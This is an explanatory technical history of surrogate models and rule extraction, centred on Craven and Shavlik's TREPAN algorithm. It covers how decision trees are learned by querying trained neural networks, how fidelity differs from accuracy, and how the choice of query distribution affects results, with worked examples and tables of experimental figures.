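# From rule extraction to model distillation and LIME: surrogate models and their fidelity since the 1990s

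## Surrogate models, queries and fidelity

A surrogate model is trained to reproduce the outputs of another model, called its target. Its training examples are labeled with the target's answers, right or wrong, instead of the known true answers used in ordinary training.

People build surrogates for two purposes. Some want to understand a target model whose workings they cannot follow, so they fit a simpler model that they can read. Others want to replace a large or slow target with a model that takes less computation to run. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a short history of the field, reserve the term for readable copies and mention the replacements only in a footnote, as relatives. The method is much the same in both cases, and the wider sense of the term covers both. Well-known examples are TREPAN, from the mid-1990s, which learns a decision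 tree by querying a network; knowledge distillation, which trains a small network on the outputs of a large one; and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. How far people can rely on a surrogate depends on how often its answers match the target's, and on which inputs.

### Classifiers, trees and networks

A classifier is a function that takes a list of values describing a case, called features, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For a heart patient, the features might include age, cholesterol and the result of an electrocardiogram, and the classes might be "disease" and "okay". A learning algorithm builds the classifier from training examples, and its developer then tests it on a separate set of cases, called the test set.

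A decision tree is a classifier made of branching questions. Craven (1996) gives a made-up example for heart disease in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The first question concerns the resting electrocardiogram. One branch leads to a test of whether cholesterol exceeds 200, another to the patient's sex, and every path ends at a leaf that carries a class. The learning algorithm grows the tree from the top. At each point it picks the test that best separates the classes among the training examples that reach that point, then repeats this on each branch. Anyone can trace a patient's path down a small tree and explain the classification.

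A neural network is also a function from inputs to classes, but it computes the class with layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and squashes the sum z into a fixed range, for instance between 0 and 1 with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The units between the input units and the output units are called hidden units. The predicted class is usually the one whose output unit has the highest value. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the true classes of the training examples.

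By the early 1990s such networks had a reputation as black boxes, a term that Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, apply to systems whose internal logic is hidden from the user. The networks' owners could print out every weight, but they had trouble making sense of them. Part of the difficulty was the number of weights. Craven's networks for six classification tasks had, on average, between 267 weights and biases for the smallest task and 10,839 for the largest, where the target was an ensemble of twenty networks. Hidden units also combine features, so the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others and even change direction. A meaningful property of the problem may also correspond to a pattern across many hidden units, while each unit takes part in many such patterns. Researchers accepted this difficulty because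 networks predicted better than trees on some problems. But in fields like medical diagnosis, users wanted to know how a system reached its decisions before they trusted it.

### Reading the weights or questioning the network

Rule extraction was the attempt to turn a trained network into if-then rules or something equally readable. One method starts from the weights. Craven illustrates it with a network of five yes/no inputs and a single output unit, which switches on when its sum exceeds zero. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. Suppose the first two inputs are on and the fifth is off. The sum is then 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and the third and fourth inputs cannot lower it, so the output is on. This gives the rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then yes". Without the condition on x5, the sum could fall to −3 and the rule would no longer hold.

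For this tiny network the rule is exact. For networks with hidden layers, researchers usually extracted rules for each hidden and output unit separately and then chained them together. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) calls this the decompositional approach. It has to treat each unit as either on or off, although trained hidden units often take values in between. The number of rules also increases as the network grows, even if the larger network computes nothing more complicated than the smaller one.

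Pedagogical extraction, the other main class in that taxonomy, ignores the network's weights and learns from its outputs. *The Truth is in There* (Johansson, König and Niklasson, 2004) describes the core idea as treating the network as an oracle. In learning theory, an oracle is a source that returns the correct class for any input a learner submits, and each submission is a membership query. Here, the "correct" class is whatever the network returns. The experimenter collects real examples or creates artificial ones (query instances), runs each through the network, and records the resulting class. A learning algorithm then fits a tree or a set of rules to these pairs of inputs and classes, without using any true labels that came with the real examples.

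The oracle can supply more labels than the original data set contains. One of Craven's data sets describes 303 heart patients, so a tree learned directly from it has only 303 labels. A tree learned from a network can have ten thousand more, each requiring one pass through the network. But the extra patients are made up, and their labels are the network's predictions, which may be wrong about who is ill.

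Early methods did not fully use this freedom. According to Craven, Saito and Nakano (1988) searched through combinations of yes/no features and checked each candidate rule by feeding the network two inputs, one that fitted the rule and one that broke its negative conditions. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), proved rules correct by working out which ranges of unit values were compatible with one another. This calculation uses the network's weights, although the finished rules relate inputs directly to classes. The method is usually labelled pedagogical, as in Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004), but the label is a little loose because the method relies on the weights.

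Searching for rules takes a lot of computation because each yes/no feature can appear in a rule, appear negated, or be absent. With n features there are 3^n possible combinations, about 3.5 billion for n = 20. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) treated rule extraction as a learning problem in which the algorithm can query the trained network, and reported that this was more efficient than conventional search. It also made rule extraction less dependent on neural networks, because an algorithm that needs only a model's outputs can be used with any classifier.

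### Fidelity depends on the inputs

Write f for the target, g for the surrogate and h for the true class, and let D be a probability distribution over inputs. Then, for an input x drawn from D:

fidelity of g = Pr[g(x) = f(x)]

accuracy of g = Pr[g(x) = h(x)]

In practice, fidelity is measured as the proportion of cases in a sample where the surrogate's output matches its target's, and accuracy as the proportion where it matches the truth. Craven measured both on test examples that the extraction algorithm had not used, because a surrogate can look better than it is on the cases used to build it, and because real test cases reflect how often each kind of case occurs in the world.

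The second reason is important because fidelity cannot be calculated until somebody chooses the distribution D. One of Craven's tasks concerns stretches of DNA described by 57 positions. With four possible bases at each position, there are about 2 × 10^34 conceivable inputs, and the data set holds 468. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tree matches its network on 98% of realistic inputs and 60% of all others, and that realistic inputs make up one hundredth of the space. The tree's fidelity is then 98% on real data and 60.4% on inputs drawn evenly from the whole space. Both figures are correct, so a fidelity figure means very little without its distribution.

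The right choice of D depends on the use. Craven accepts sampling evenly when someone wants a description that is equally good everywhere, but prefers realistic inputs because a concise tree often cannot match a network everywhere and should match it where cases occur. Thrun instead measured coverage for a robot arm by volume, which gives every possible joint setting equal weight, whether or not the arm ever uses it. Ten thousand rules covered 84.4% of that volume.

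Fidelity measured on real data can also overstate how well a surrogate imitates a network. If the network returns "healthy" for 95 of every 100 patients, a program that always returns "healthy" has a fidelity of 95%, even though it reproduces none of the network's diagnoses of disease.

The word "local" has changed its meaning since Craven's 1996 thesis. There, a "local" method of rule extraction describes a single hidden or output unit at a time, and a "global" method relates the network's inputs directly to its output classes. Today, as in Molnar and colleagues, "local" refers to individual predictions, and the distinction depends on the choice of D. A local surrogate such as LIME has to match its target only near one chosen input, so D covers only the neighbourhood of that input, while a global surrogate has to match over the whole range of inputs. A method that extracts rules unit by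 unit and joins them into an account of the entire network would now be called global, although it was local in Craven's sense.

### What agreement reveals about accuracy

If a two-class network is right on 90 of 100 test cases and a tree agrees with it on 85, the tree is not necessarily less accurate than the network.

The tree and the network disagree on 15 cases, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them is right in each. Let k be the number of disagreements that fall among the network's 10 errors. The tree is right on those k cases and wrong on the other 15 − k, which the network classifies correctly. The tree is therefore right on 90 + k − (15 − k) = 75 + 2k cases. Since k can be anything from 0 to 10, the tree's accuracy can be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

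| Network errors the tree corrects (k) | Correct answers the tree spoils | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 75% | 85% |
| 5 | 10 | 85% | 85% |
| 10 | 5 | 95% | 85% |

Craven's DNA task provides a real case with similar numbers. The networks, trained to recognise promoters (sites where the copying of a gene begins), were right on 90.6% of test sequences. The trees that TREPAN extracted agreed with them on 89.1%. Those two figures allow the trees' accuracy to be anywhere from 79.7% to 98.5%; Craven measured 87.4%. Given that accuracy, of the 51 or so sequences on which the trees and networks differed, the trees must have been right on about 18 and the networks on about 33.

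Similar accuracy does not establish fidelity either. Two classifiers that are each right on 90 cases in 100 can disagree on as many as 20, if their errors never coincide. Johansson and colleagues overlook this when they offer, under the heading of fidelity, evidence that their extracted rules performed about as well as the networks.

### To explain or to replace

Zhou saw that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When the network gets a case wrong, a surrogate can match the network only by copying the error, which lowers its accuracy. Several researchers had found extracted rules that were more accurate than the original network, and perfect fidelity would reduce the accuracy of such rules to the network's level.

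Zhou argued that the way to evaluate extracted rules depends on their purpose. If the aim is an accurate and readable system, the network is only a tool for producing it, and fidelity should not count. Accuracy should be ignored when the aim is to understand the network, because rules that correct the network's mistakes misrepresent how it works. This second recommendation seems right, since an auditor looking for a network's errors needs a surrogate that repeats them. The first is too simple. Anyone who trains a replacement on the target's outputs is training for fidelity even when accuracy is the goal, and a replacement that must fit into an existing system may cause trouble by disagreeing with the old model, whichever of them is right.

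An experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that a surrogate can work better as a replacement for a model than as an explanation of it. They trained networks to forecast, four weeks ahead, whether an unusually large share of people interviewed would name a given make of car first when asked about advertising. For Hyundai, the networks' combined forecast was right in 37 of the 50 test weeks (74%), and a short rule extracted from those networks was right in 47 (94%). The two must therefore have disagreed in at least ten weeks, so the rule's fidelity was at most 80%. The rule looks like a clear improvement as a replacement, at least on this small test, but it is much weaker as an explanation. In at least one week out of five, an advertiser who consulted the rule to find out why the networks had made their forecast would have read reasons for the opposite forecast.

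## TREPAN, a decision tree learned by questioning a network

Treating rule extraction as a learning problem still requires choosing which queries to put to the network and what kind of description to learn from the answers. In their 1994 paper, Craven and Shavlik chose to learn rules, and described one algorithm for conjunctive rules, whose conditions must all hold, and another for m-of-n rules, which require only a stated number of their conditions to hold. According to Craven's thesis, this early method used subset queries. A subset query specifies a region of inputs, such as all patients with a normal electrocardiogram and cholesterol below 200, and tests whether the network puts every input in that region in the same class.

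Both choices caused problems. For a network without hidden units, a program can answer a subset query by checking the worst case for each free input, as with the five-input network described earlier. With hidden units, answering the query requires proving a rule correct, and the available methods, such as Thrun's, may confirm only rules that are narrower than necessary. Rules also leave some inputs uncovered, and these become harder to find as the program extracts more rules.

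Craven and Shavlik changed both choices in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a paper for the 1995 NIPS conference. Their algorithm, TREPAN, learns a decision tree, in which every possible input ends at some leaf. It uses only membership queries. Craven gives "trees parroting networks" as one reading of the name.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN starts from a trained network and that network's training examples, and proceeds as follows.

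1. Run every training example through the network and replace its true class with the network's answer.
2. Begin with a single leaf, which all the examples reach, and put it in a queue.
3. Take from the queue the leaf n with the highest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)).
4. If too few training examples reach that leaf, create query instances to make up the minimum sample, and label them with the network.
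5. Choose a test that separates the classes in this sample, and turn the leaf into an internal node with two new leaves below it.
6. Put each new leaf in the queue, unless nearly everything that reaches it belongs to one class.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit.

In step 3, reach(n) is the estimated fraction of all instances that arrive at leaf n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the leaf's class matches the network's. The product reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)) is the share of all instances on which the tree and the network disagree at that leaf. The sum of these values over all leaves is the tree's total disagreement with the network.

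Ordinary tree learning chooses its lower tests on very little data, because each split divides the training examples. After four even splits, only about 19 of the 303 heart patients would remain at each node. The minimum sample in step 4 addresses this weakness. In the 1995 experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 instances before every split. The query instances must satisfy all the tests on the path to the leaf, but TREPAN otherwise draws their values at random, according to how often each value occurs in the training data.

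The tests themselves are m-of-n expressions, an idea from ID2-of-3, a tree-learning program that Murphy and Pazzani published in 1991. An m-of-n expression lists n conditions and is true when at least m of them hold. With three yes/no features a, b and c, the expression 2-of-{a, not b, c} is true in any of these cases:

- a is true and b is false;
- a is true and c is true;
- b is false and c is true.

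It is also true when all three conditions hold. The top test in one of Craven's heart trees works the same way, classifying a patient as "okay" if at least four of ten conditions hold, including a normal resting electrocardiogram, no angina during exercise, and being female.

TREPAN builds an m-of-n test by hill-climbing, making one small change at a time and keeping it only if it improves the result. It starts from the best test on a single feature. Each change adds a condition and either leaves m as it is or raises it by one. TREPAN does not use the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path, because finding an instance that satisfies several overlapping tests can be computationally very hard.

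Two rules stop the tree's growth, one of which applies to individual leaves. A leaf is finished when the probability that p is below 1 − ε is less than δ, where p is the proportion of instances at the leaf that belong to its most common class. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05. In his thesis, Craven calculates that this takes z²(1 − ε)/ε answers if they all agree, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For these settings, z is 1.645 and the formula gives 51.4, so 52 identical answers are enough.

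The other rule is a user-set limit on the number of internal nodes. A tree that matches a network closely may be too big to read. Sometimes no finite tree of single-feature tests can match it exactly, for instance when the boundary between two classes runs diagonally across two continuous features. Craven and Shavlik explain in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* that TREPAN expands the best leaf first to give the user control over the tree's size, since the user can stop at any point and keep the most useful nodes found so far.

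Expanding nodes in the order given by the formula in step 3 let the user stop at, say, nine nodes, but it seems to have brought little other benefit. On six classification tasks, Craven compared TREPAN with a version that added a whole level of the tree at a time, growing from one node to three, then seven. At equal sizes, the two versions had nearly the same fidelity on every task.

### One expansion in small numbers

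Suppose, with invented figures, that a tree has three leaves in the queue and that the minimum sample is 20 instead of 1,000.

| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity | Reach × (1 − fidelity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

The tree disagrees with the network on 26% of instances, so its fidelity is 74%. TREPAN expands leaf B because it accounts for the most disagreement, even though leaf A receives more instances and leaf C has lower fidelity.

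Six training examples reach B, so TREPAN creates 14 query instances and labels them with the network. The 20 instances fall into eight combinations of the features a, b and c:

| a | b | c | Instances | Network's class | Conditions met in {a, not b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | 3 | yes | 3 |
| true | false | false | 4 | yes | 2 |
| true | true | true | 3 | yes | 2 |
| false | false | true | 2 | yes | 2 |
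| true | true | false | 1 | no | 1 |
| false | false | false | 2 | no | 1 |
| false | true | true | 2 | no | 1 |
| false | true | false | 3 | no | 0 |

With 12 instances in "yes" and 8 in "no", the uncertainty about the class, measured as entropy, is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits. A good test removes as much of this uncertainty as possible. The best single feature is a, which removes 0.39 bits by sending 10 "yes" and 1 "no" down one branch and 2 "yes" and 7 "no" down the other.

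The search then tries adding conditions. The test 1-of-{a, not b} removes 0.43 bits, so TREPAN keeps it (1-of-{a, c} would do equally well). Adding c and raising m to 2 gives 2-of-{a, not b, c}, which separates the two classes completely and removes all 0.97 bits. The 1995 version of TREPAN adjusts these figures for the sizes of the two branches but selects the same tests here.

The expansion removes B's disagreement with the network, at least on this sample, and raises the tree's estimated fidelity from 74% to 86%. Splitting on feature a alone would have left 3 of the 20 instances wrong, for a fidelity of 81.5%. An ordinary tree, with one feature per test, would need five internal nodes to express the same test. The new leaves hold 12 and 8 instances, too few to meet the requirement of 52 identical answers, so TREPAN would query the network further before treating them as finished. If both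 are finished, it moves on to leaf C.

### Extracted trees against trees trained on the data

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class problems. They used the 303 heart patients, the 468 promoter sequences, 20,000 stretches of DNA, some of which code for protein, and the voting records of 435 members of the US House of Representatives. In the last problem, the classifier had to predict each member's party from their votes. Craven and Shavlik left out the vote on freezing physicians' fees to make this harder.

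Craven and Shavlik divided each data set into ten parts (four for protein coding) and tested on each part in turn after training on the rest. The networks had at most one layer of hidden units. TREPAN extracted a tree of up to 15 internal nodes from every network. For comparison, they also trained trees on the true labels with ID2-of-3 and with C4.5, a standard program by Ross Quinlan that tests one feature at a time. Both programs then pruned branches that were unlikely to help on new cases.

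| Task | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 74.6% | 71.0% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 87.8% | 89.2% |

On all four tasks, the tree extracted from the network was more accurate than either tree trained directly on the data. The differences were statistically significant except on promoters. This is surprising because TREPAN never uses the true labels and copies a model that is sometimes wrong. The likely reason is that the network had generalised better than the trees, and that it could label as many examples as TREPAN needed. The m-of-n tests cannot fully explain the result, since ID2-of-3 uses them too.

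The benefit varied widely. On heart disease, with only 303 patients, TREPAN recovered 10.8 of the 13.5 percentage points separating C4.5 from the network. On protein coding, with 20,000 examples, it recovered 1.1 of 3.8. This fits the idea that extra labels help most where real ones are scarce, but four data sets are too few to establish it.

The choice of tasks also limits the result. Craven chose the thesis's classification tasks, including these four, because networks did better on them than trees. When a network is no more accurate than an ordinary tree, there is less reason to expect a gain from extracting a tree from it.

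Craven and Shavlik measured tree size by the number of internal nodes and by the number of symbols in the tests. A test on one feature counts as one symbol, and an m-of-n test counts as n.

| Task | Nodes: TREPAN | Nodes: ID2-of-3 | Nodes: C4.5 | Symbols: TREPAN | Symbols: ID2-of-3 | Symbols: C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 15.7 | 17.5 | 20.8 | 48.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 12.6 | 11.2 | 23.8 | 47.5 | 11.2 |
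| Protein coding | 10.0 | 66.0 | 155.0 | 36.0 | 455.3 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 19.2 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 77.3 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees always had the fewest nodes. Measured by number of symbols, they were much smaller than C4.5's on protein coding, about the same size on heart disease and voting, and twice as large on promoters.

### Which of the network's errors the tree repeats

The promoter figures show how loosely a fairly accurate tree can follow its network. Let c be the share of test sequences on which the tree is right and the network wrong, and s the share on which the network is right and the tree wrong. The two shares add up to the total disagreement, and their difference is the gap in accuracy:

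c + s = 100 − 85.7 = 14.3

c − s = 87.6 − 90.6 = −3.0

This gives c = 5.65 and s = 8.65. The tree was right in 5.65/14.3, or about 40%, of its disagreements with the network. In a data set of 468 sequences, that is about 26 of 67 disagreements.

The same figures show how many of the network's errors the tree repeated. The network misclassified 9.4% of sequences. The tree classified 5.65 percentage points of these correctly, so it repeated the other 3.75 points, or 40% of the network's errors. The same calculation works for the other three tasks.

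| Task | Cases of disagreement | Disagreements in which the tree was right | Network errors that the tree repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 5.9% | 27% | 90% |
| Promoters | 14.3% | 40% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 7.6% | 32% | 58% |
| Voting | 4.1% | 33% | 83% |

Anyone who studied the promoter tree to find the network's errors would miss six in ten of them. On protein coding, the trees missed four in ten, even though fidelity was 92.4%. Fidelity can be high despite these misses because an accurate network makes few errors, and most of the agreement comes from cases that both models get right.

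### Why the thesis reports higher fidelity

A year later, Craven repeated the four tests with a minimum sample of 10,000 instances instead of 1,000 and a size limit of 31 internal nodes instead of 15. TREPAN now held back a tenth of the training data and returned whichever tree in the growing sequence best matched the network on that data.

Craven also changed the search for tests. Hill-climbing can go wrong at the first step. If the right test is 2-of-{not a, not b, not c}, then a and "not a" split the data equally well as starting points, but a search that starts from a will not find that test. The thesis version kept the two best candidates at each stage. It also lengthened a test only if doing so made a statistically significant difference to how the test divided the instances.

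| Task | Fidelity, 1995 | Fidelity, 1996 | Nodes, 1995 | Nodes, 1996 | Symbols, 1995 | Symbols, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 96.0% | 11.8 | 10.7 | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 89.1% | 9.2 | 11.7 | 23.8 | 105.5 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 10.0 | 9.0 | 36.0 | 70.5 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 96.8% | 11.2 | 11.5 | 20.8 | 29.7 |

(For voting, the summary of Craven's chapter has 97.7%, but the table of results has 96.8%.)

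Fidelity rose on every task. Craven did not test the new settings separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The higher size limit probably mattered little, because the trees had about as many nodes as before. The tests within them were longer, especially on promoters, where the average tree contained more than four times as many symbols as before.

The promoter trees' accuracy also fell slightly, from 87.6% to 87.4%, while their fidelity rose by 3.4 points. By the calculation above, they repeated about 59% of the network's errors instead of 40%, so part of the gain in fidelity came from copying mistakes.

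### Ensembles, exchange rates and elevators

The thesis adds two classification tasks. In NETtalk, the classifier takes a window of seven letters from an English word and predicts the stress of the middle one. This is the only one of the six tasks where a tree trained directly on the data beat TREPAN. An improved version of ID2-of-3 reached 85.3% accuracy and TREPAN 83.9%, a statistically significant difference. Craven attributes most of the difference to TREPAN's limit of 31 internal nodes, since the ID2-of-3 trees averaged 137. Fidelity on this task kept rising as the trees grew, so a tree small enough to read is less faithful to the network.

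The other new task is to diagnose faults in local telephone lines. Each target was an ensemble, which combines the weighted predictions of twenty networks. TREPAN needed no change because it uses only the combined prediction. The ensembles were 65.3% accurate, TREPAN's trees 63.3% and C4.5's 60.7%. The extracted trees agreed with the ensembles on 89.3% of cases and had fewer than ten internal nodes on average. According to Craven, earlier work had applied rule-extraction methods only to single networks.

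Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had trained without rule extraction in mind. Weigend and colleagues had built one of these to predict daily changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Its output is a number, so Craven had TREPAN model only whether the network predicted a rise or a fall. The network was right on 133 of the 216 test days, TREPAN's tree on 131, the improved ID2-of-3 on 128 and C4.5 on 114. C4.5 did no better than the rule that tomorrow's change will have the same direction as today's.

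*Understanding Time-Series Networks*, a 1997 journal article on the same network, states the result more strongly, reporting that the tree is as accurate as the network and that trees trained directly on the data are not. With so few test days, none of the differences in the thesis was statistically significant at the 5% level, and TREPAN's lead over ID2-of-3 was three days.

The tree was also a rather poor copy of the network, agreeing with it on only about 80% of days. It reached that level with its first node and hardly improved afterwards. It must therefore have been right on nearly half of the days when the two disagreed. Craven attributes the disagreement to the network's many predictions close to zero, where a tiny difference turns a predicted rise into a predicted fall. When Craven simulated trading on the predictions, the tree's profits and losses over time closely followed the network's.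 This suggests that the two mostly agreed on days with large predicted changes.

Crites and Barto's elevator network decided whether a car in a simulated ten-storey building should stop at the next floor or continue. It had learned by trial and error over 60,000 simulated hours. Craven recorded 16,623 of its decisions during 30 hours of purely downward traffic and gave them to TREPAN, which produced a tree with four internal nodes. The tree agreed with the network on 89.4% of decisions in new downward traffic, 90.8% when there was also upward traffic, and 91.9% when the upward traffic doubled.

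Again, in most of the disagreements the network's estimates for stopping and continuing were almost equal. Craven suggests adding a third class, "either", for such cases. The tree held up under unfamiliar traffic, which is encouraging, but Craven recorded the test cases while the network was running the elevators. A tree in control would make some different decisions, which could lead to situations that never arose under the network.

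### What Craven left unsolved

Craven lists three main limitations of TREPAN. One is that it cannot describe a network's numerical predictions, only classes derived from them, such as "up" and "down". Another is that it sometimes finds no tree that is both small and faithful. This happens with the promoter networks, which give weight to many of the 57 positions, so a tree needs many tests to account for them all.

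The third limitation is theoretical. Craven proves that the work of expanding one node grows no faster than m²n³v², where m is the number of instances in the sample, n the number of features and v the largest number of values a feature can take. Doubling the number of features multiplies this bound by eight, whereas it squares the 3^n combinations that a search for rules may have to examine. But the bound covers only a single node, so a user cannot work out from it how many nodes, or how much computing time, a tree will need to reach a fidelity of, say, 95%.

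Craven also concedes that comprehensibility is hard to measure. In the thesis, he uses tree size as a stand-in, assuming that simpler descriptions are easier to understand, other things being equal, and cites psychological studies in which people preferred simple concepts. He reports no test of whether people could follow the trees.

Size is a weak proxy for comprehensibility here because the result depends on what one counts. *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* describes the trees from TREPAN and C4.5 as roughly comparable in size, but its table for promoters gives 105.5 feature references (the same count as symbols) for TREPAN and 7.0 for C4.5. Craven's experiments with m-of-n tests raise the same problem. TREPAN usually reached higher fidelity with these tests than with single-feature tests for the same number of nodes, but Craven points out that a node with a long test is not equivalent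 to a node with a short one.

The tree Craven prints for protein coding has only two internal nodes. One tests whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the other tests whether at least 14 of 28 do. Each condition is the presence or absence of a particular three-letter word of DNA. A person can check a sequence against this tree by counting, but would find it much harder to learn from the tree what the network responds to. Writing the test on 28 conditions alone as ordinary if-then rules would take 40,116,600 rules.

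## Craven's tests of where queries should come from

TREPAN can send a network any input and get a class back, even if no real case could match it. In the thesis experiments, it used at least 10,000 instances to choose each test, but Craven's heart data covered only 303 patients. About 97% of the sample at the top of a heart tree was therefore artificial, and the proportion grew further down the tree. Drawing these artificial instances requires choosing a distribution, just as measuring fidelity does.

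TREPAN could sample uniformly, giving every possible value of a feature the same chance, or sample in a way that imitates the real data. Craven chose to imitate the data because a small tree often cannot match its network everywhere.

Queries that resemble the data can sometimes be real inputs rather than artificial ones. TREPAN can use real inputs without their true classes, because the network labels them. For example, biologists had large amounts of DNA sequence whose function they did not know, and a robot can record its own sensor readings.

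Learning theory gives another reason to prefer real inputs. In the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, some algorithms are guaranteed to very probably produce a hypothesis with a small error on a distribution D, given enough examples from D. For an extracted tree, that error is one minus its fidelity. The known guarantees cover only restricted kinds of tree, and Craven points out that even these guarantees no longer hold if the examples come from an estimate of D.

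There are not always enough real inputs, so by default TREPAN draws its query instances from an instance model, which is an estimate of the data distribution.

### One feature at a time

TREPAN's instance model describes each feature separately, using frequency counts for discrete features. If 70% of the patients in the training data are men, each query instance has a 70% chance of being male, unless a test higher in the tree restricts the choice.

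For a continuous feature, TREPAN uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every value in the training data and averages the curves. With m training examples whose values are μ₁, …, μₘ, the estimated density is

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/(σ√(2π))) exp(−(x − μⱼ)²/(2σ²)), with σ = 1/√m.

Each curve has a standard deviation of 0.1 with 100 examples and 0.01 with 10,000, so the estimate is smooth when data are scarce and becomes more detailed as they accumulate. These widths suit features scaled to a small range. For cholesterol in its usual units, where 200 is typical, curves this narrow would do little more than repeat the recorded values.

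As the training set grows, the estimate for each feature converges to that feature's true distribution, but the model can still be wrong about how often combinations of feature values occur.

### Combinations that never occur

In an invented example, a data set describes 100 patients by two yes/no features, "smokes now" and "has never smoked". Forty patients smoke, forty have never smoked, and twenty have quit, so each feature is true for 40% of patients. If TREPAN draws the two features independently, the probability of each combination is the product of the separate probabilities.

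| Smokes now | Has never smoked | Real patients | Query instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 40% | 24% |
| no | yes | 40% | 24% |
| no | no | 20% | 36% |
| yes | yes | 0% | 16% |

Sixteen percent of the query instances describe someone who both smokes and has never smoked. Former smokers are also nearly twice as common as they should be.

The network still returns a class for the impossible patients, although its training data didn't show how to classify them. Suppose a leaf's path tests neither feature, and the tree and the network both classify every real patient there as "okay", but the network classifies the impossible ones as "disease". If nearly all the instances at the leaf are artificial, TREPAN will estimate the leaf's fidelity at about 84%. It may then expand this leaf before one where the tree is wrong about real patients, using up part of its size limit without improving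 the tree on real cases.

The problem gets worse with more features. With five such pairs, each independent of the others, only 42% (0.84⁵) of query instances would be free of contradictions.

One of the first rule-extraction methods guarded against this. According to Craven and Shavlik's 1997 article, Saito and Nakano searched only combinations of conditions that appeared together in the training set, so their program would never have considered a rule about people who both smoke and have never smoked.

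### Re-estimating the model inside the tree

The thesis version of TREPAN deals with part of the problem by re-estimating the distributions at nodes inside the tree. Once the tree has split the patients on "smokes now", TREPAN can count how many patients in each branch have never smoked. The count is zero among the 40 current smokers, so the impossible combination disappears. In the other branch, 40 of 60 patients have never smoked, and the model reproduces that share. This method captures only dependencies on features that the tree has already tested on the path to the node.

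Each new estimate, however, is based on fewer examples. TREPAN therefore compares the training examples at a node with those at the nearest node above it that has its own model. It compares each discrete feature with a χ² test and each continuous feature with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions. It adopts a new model only if at least one feature differs significantly.

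Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm, so TREPAN divides the significance level among them (the Bonferroni correction). Craven set the overall level at 0.10, so with the 23 features in the telephone data, each test would have to reach about 0.004. A node with few examples will rarely pass, so it will usually keep the model from the node above it.

The m-of-n tests can also distort the sample. In an example from Craven, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and x₂ is true half the time. To reach a certain node, an instance must have x₁ above 0.4 and also satisfy 1-of-{x₁ < 0.6, x₂ is true}. When x₁ is above 0.4, the two conditions in the second test have probabilities 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN picks one of them to enforce, with probabilities in the same ratio (2/5 and 3/5), and draws the other feature without enforcing its condition.

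The procedure does not quite sample from the joint distribution of the features given the tests, although Craven describes the result that way. It makes both conditions true in 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 40% of the instances it draws, but both are true in only (1/6)/(2/3) = 25% of all instances that satisfy the tests. So even when the features are independent, TREPAN draws too many instances that meet more conditions than they need to.

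### Three variants on six tasks

Craven compared the standard algorithm with three variants on his six classification tasks. One variant used a single instance model for the whole tree. Another sampled queries uniformly. The third used no queries and learned only from the training examples, which the network still labeled. He let the trees grow to 31 internal nodes and measured fidelity on test cases after each new node.

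Using a single instance model instead of re-estimating it inside the tree made almost no difference on any task, though re-estimating took little computation. Craven suggests that either the local models did not describe the data any better, or a better description did not help.

The other two variants had larger effects. The second column of the table shows roughly what share of the instances in the standard algorithm's first sample were artificial, calculated from the size of each training set.

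| Task | Artificial share of first sample | Uniform sampling | No query instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 97% | Considerably worse | Worse |
| NETtalk | 50% | Considerably worse | Worse |
| Promoters | 96% | No considerable loss | Worse |
| Protein coding | None | No considerable loss | Little difference |
| Voting | 96% | No considerable loss | Little difference |
| Telephone faults | 75% | Considerably worse | Considerably better |

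Each change clearly reduced fidelity on three tasks, two of which were heart disease and NETtalk in both cases. The third was telephone faults for uniform sampling, where the drop was especially large, and promoters for removing the query instances.

Some of these results are easy to explain. NETtalk's inputs are letters in English words, but uniform sampling makes q as common as e. On protein coding, each run had about 15,000 training examples, so TREPAN needed no artificial instances at the top of the tree, and the source of such instances could matter only lower down.

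The heart disease and promoter training sets, by contrast, were too small to do without queries. Trees grown without queries could fit the training examples completely before reaching 31 nodes, and their fidelity on test cases often fell as they grew.

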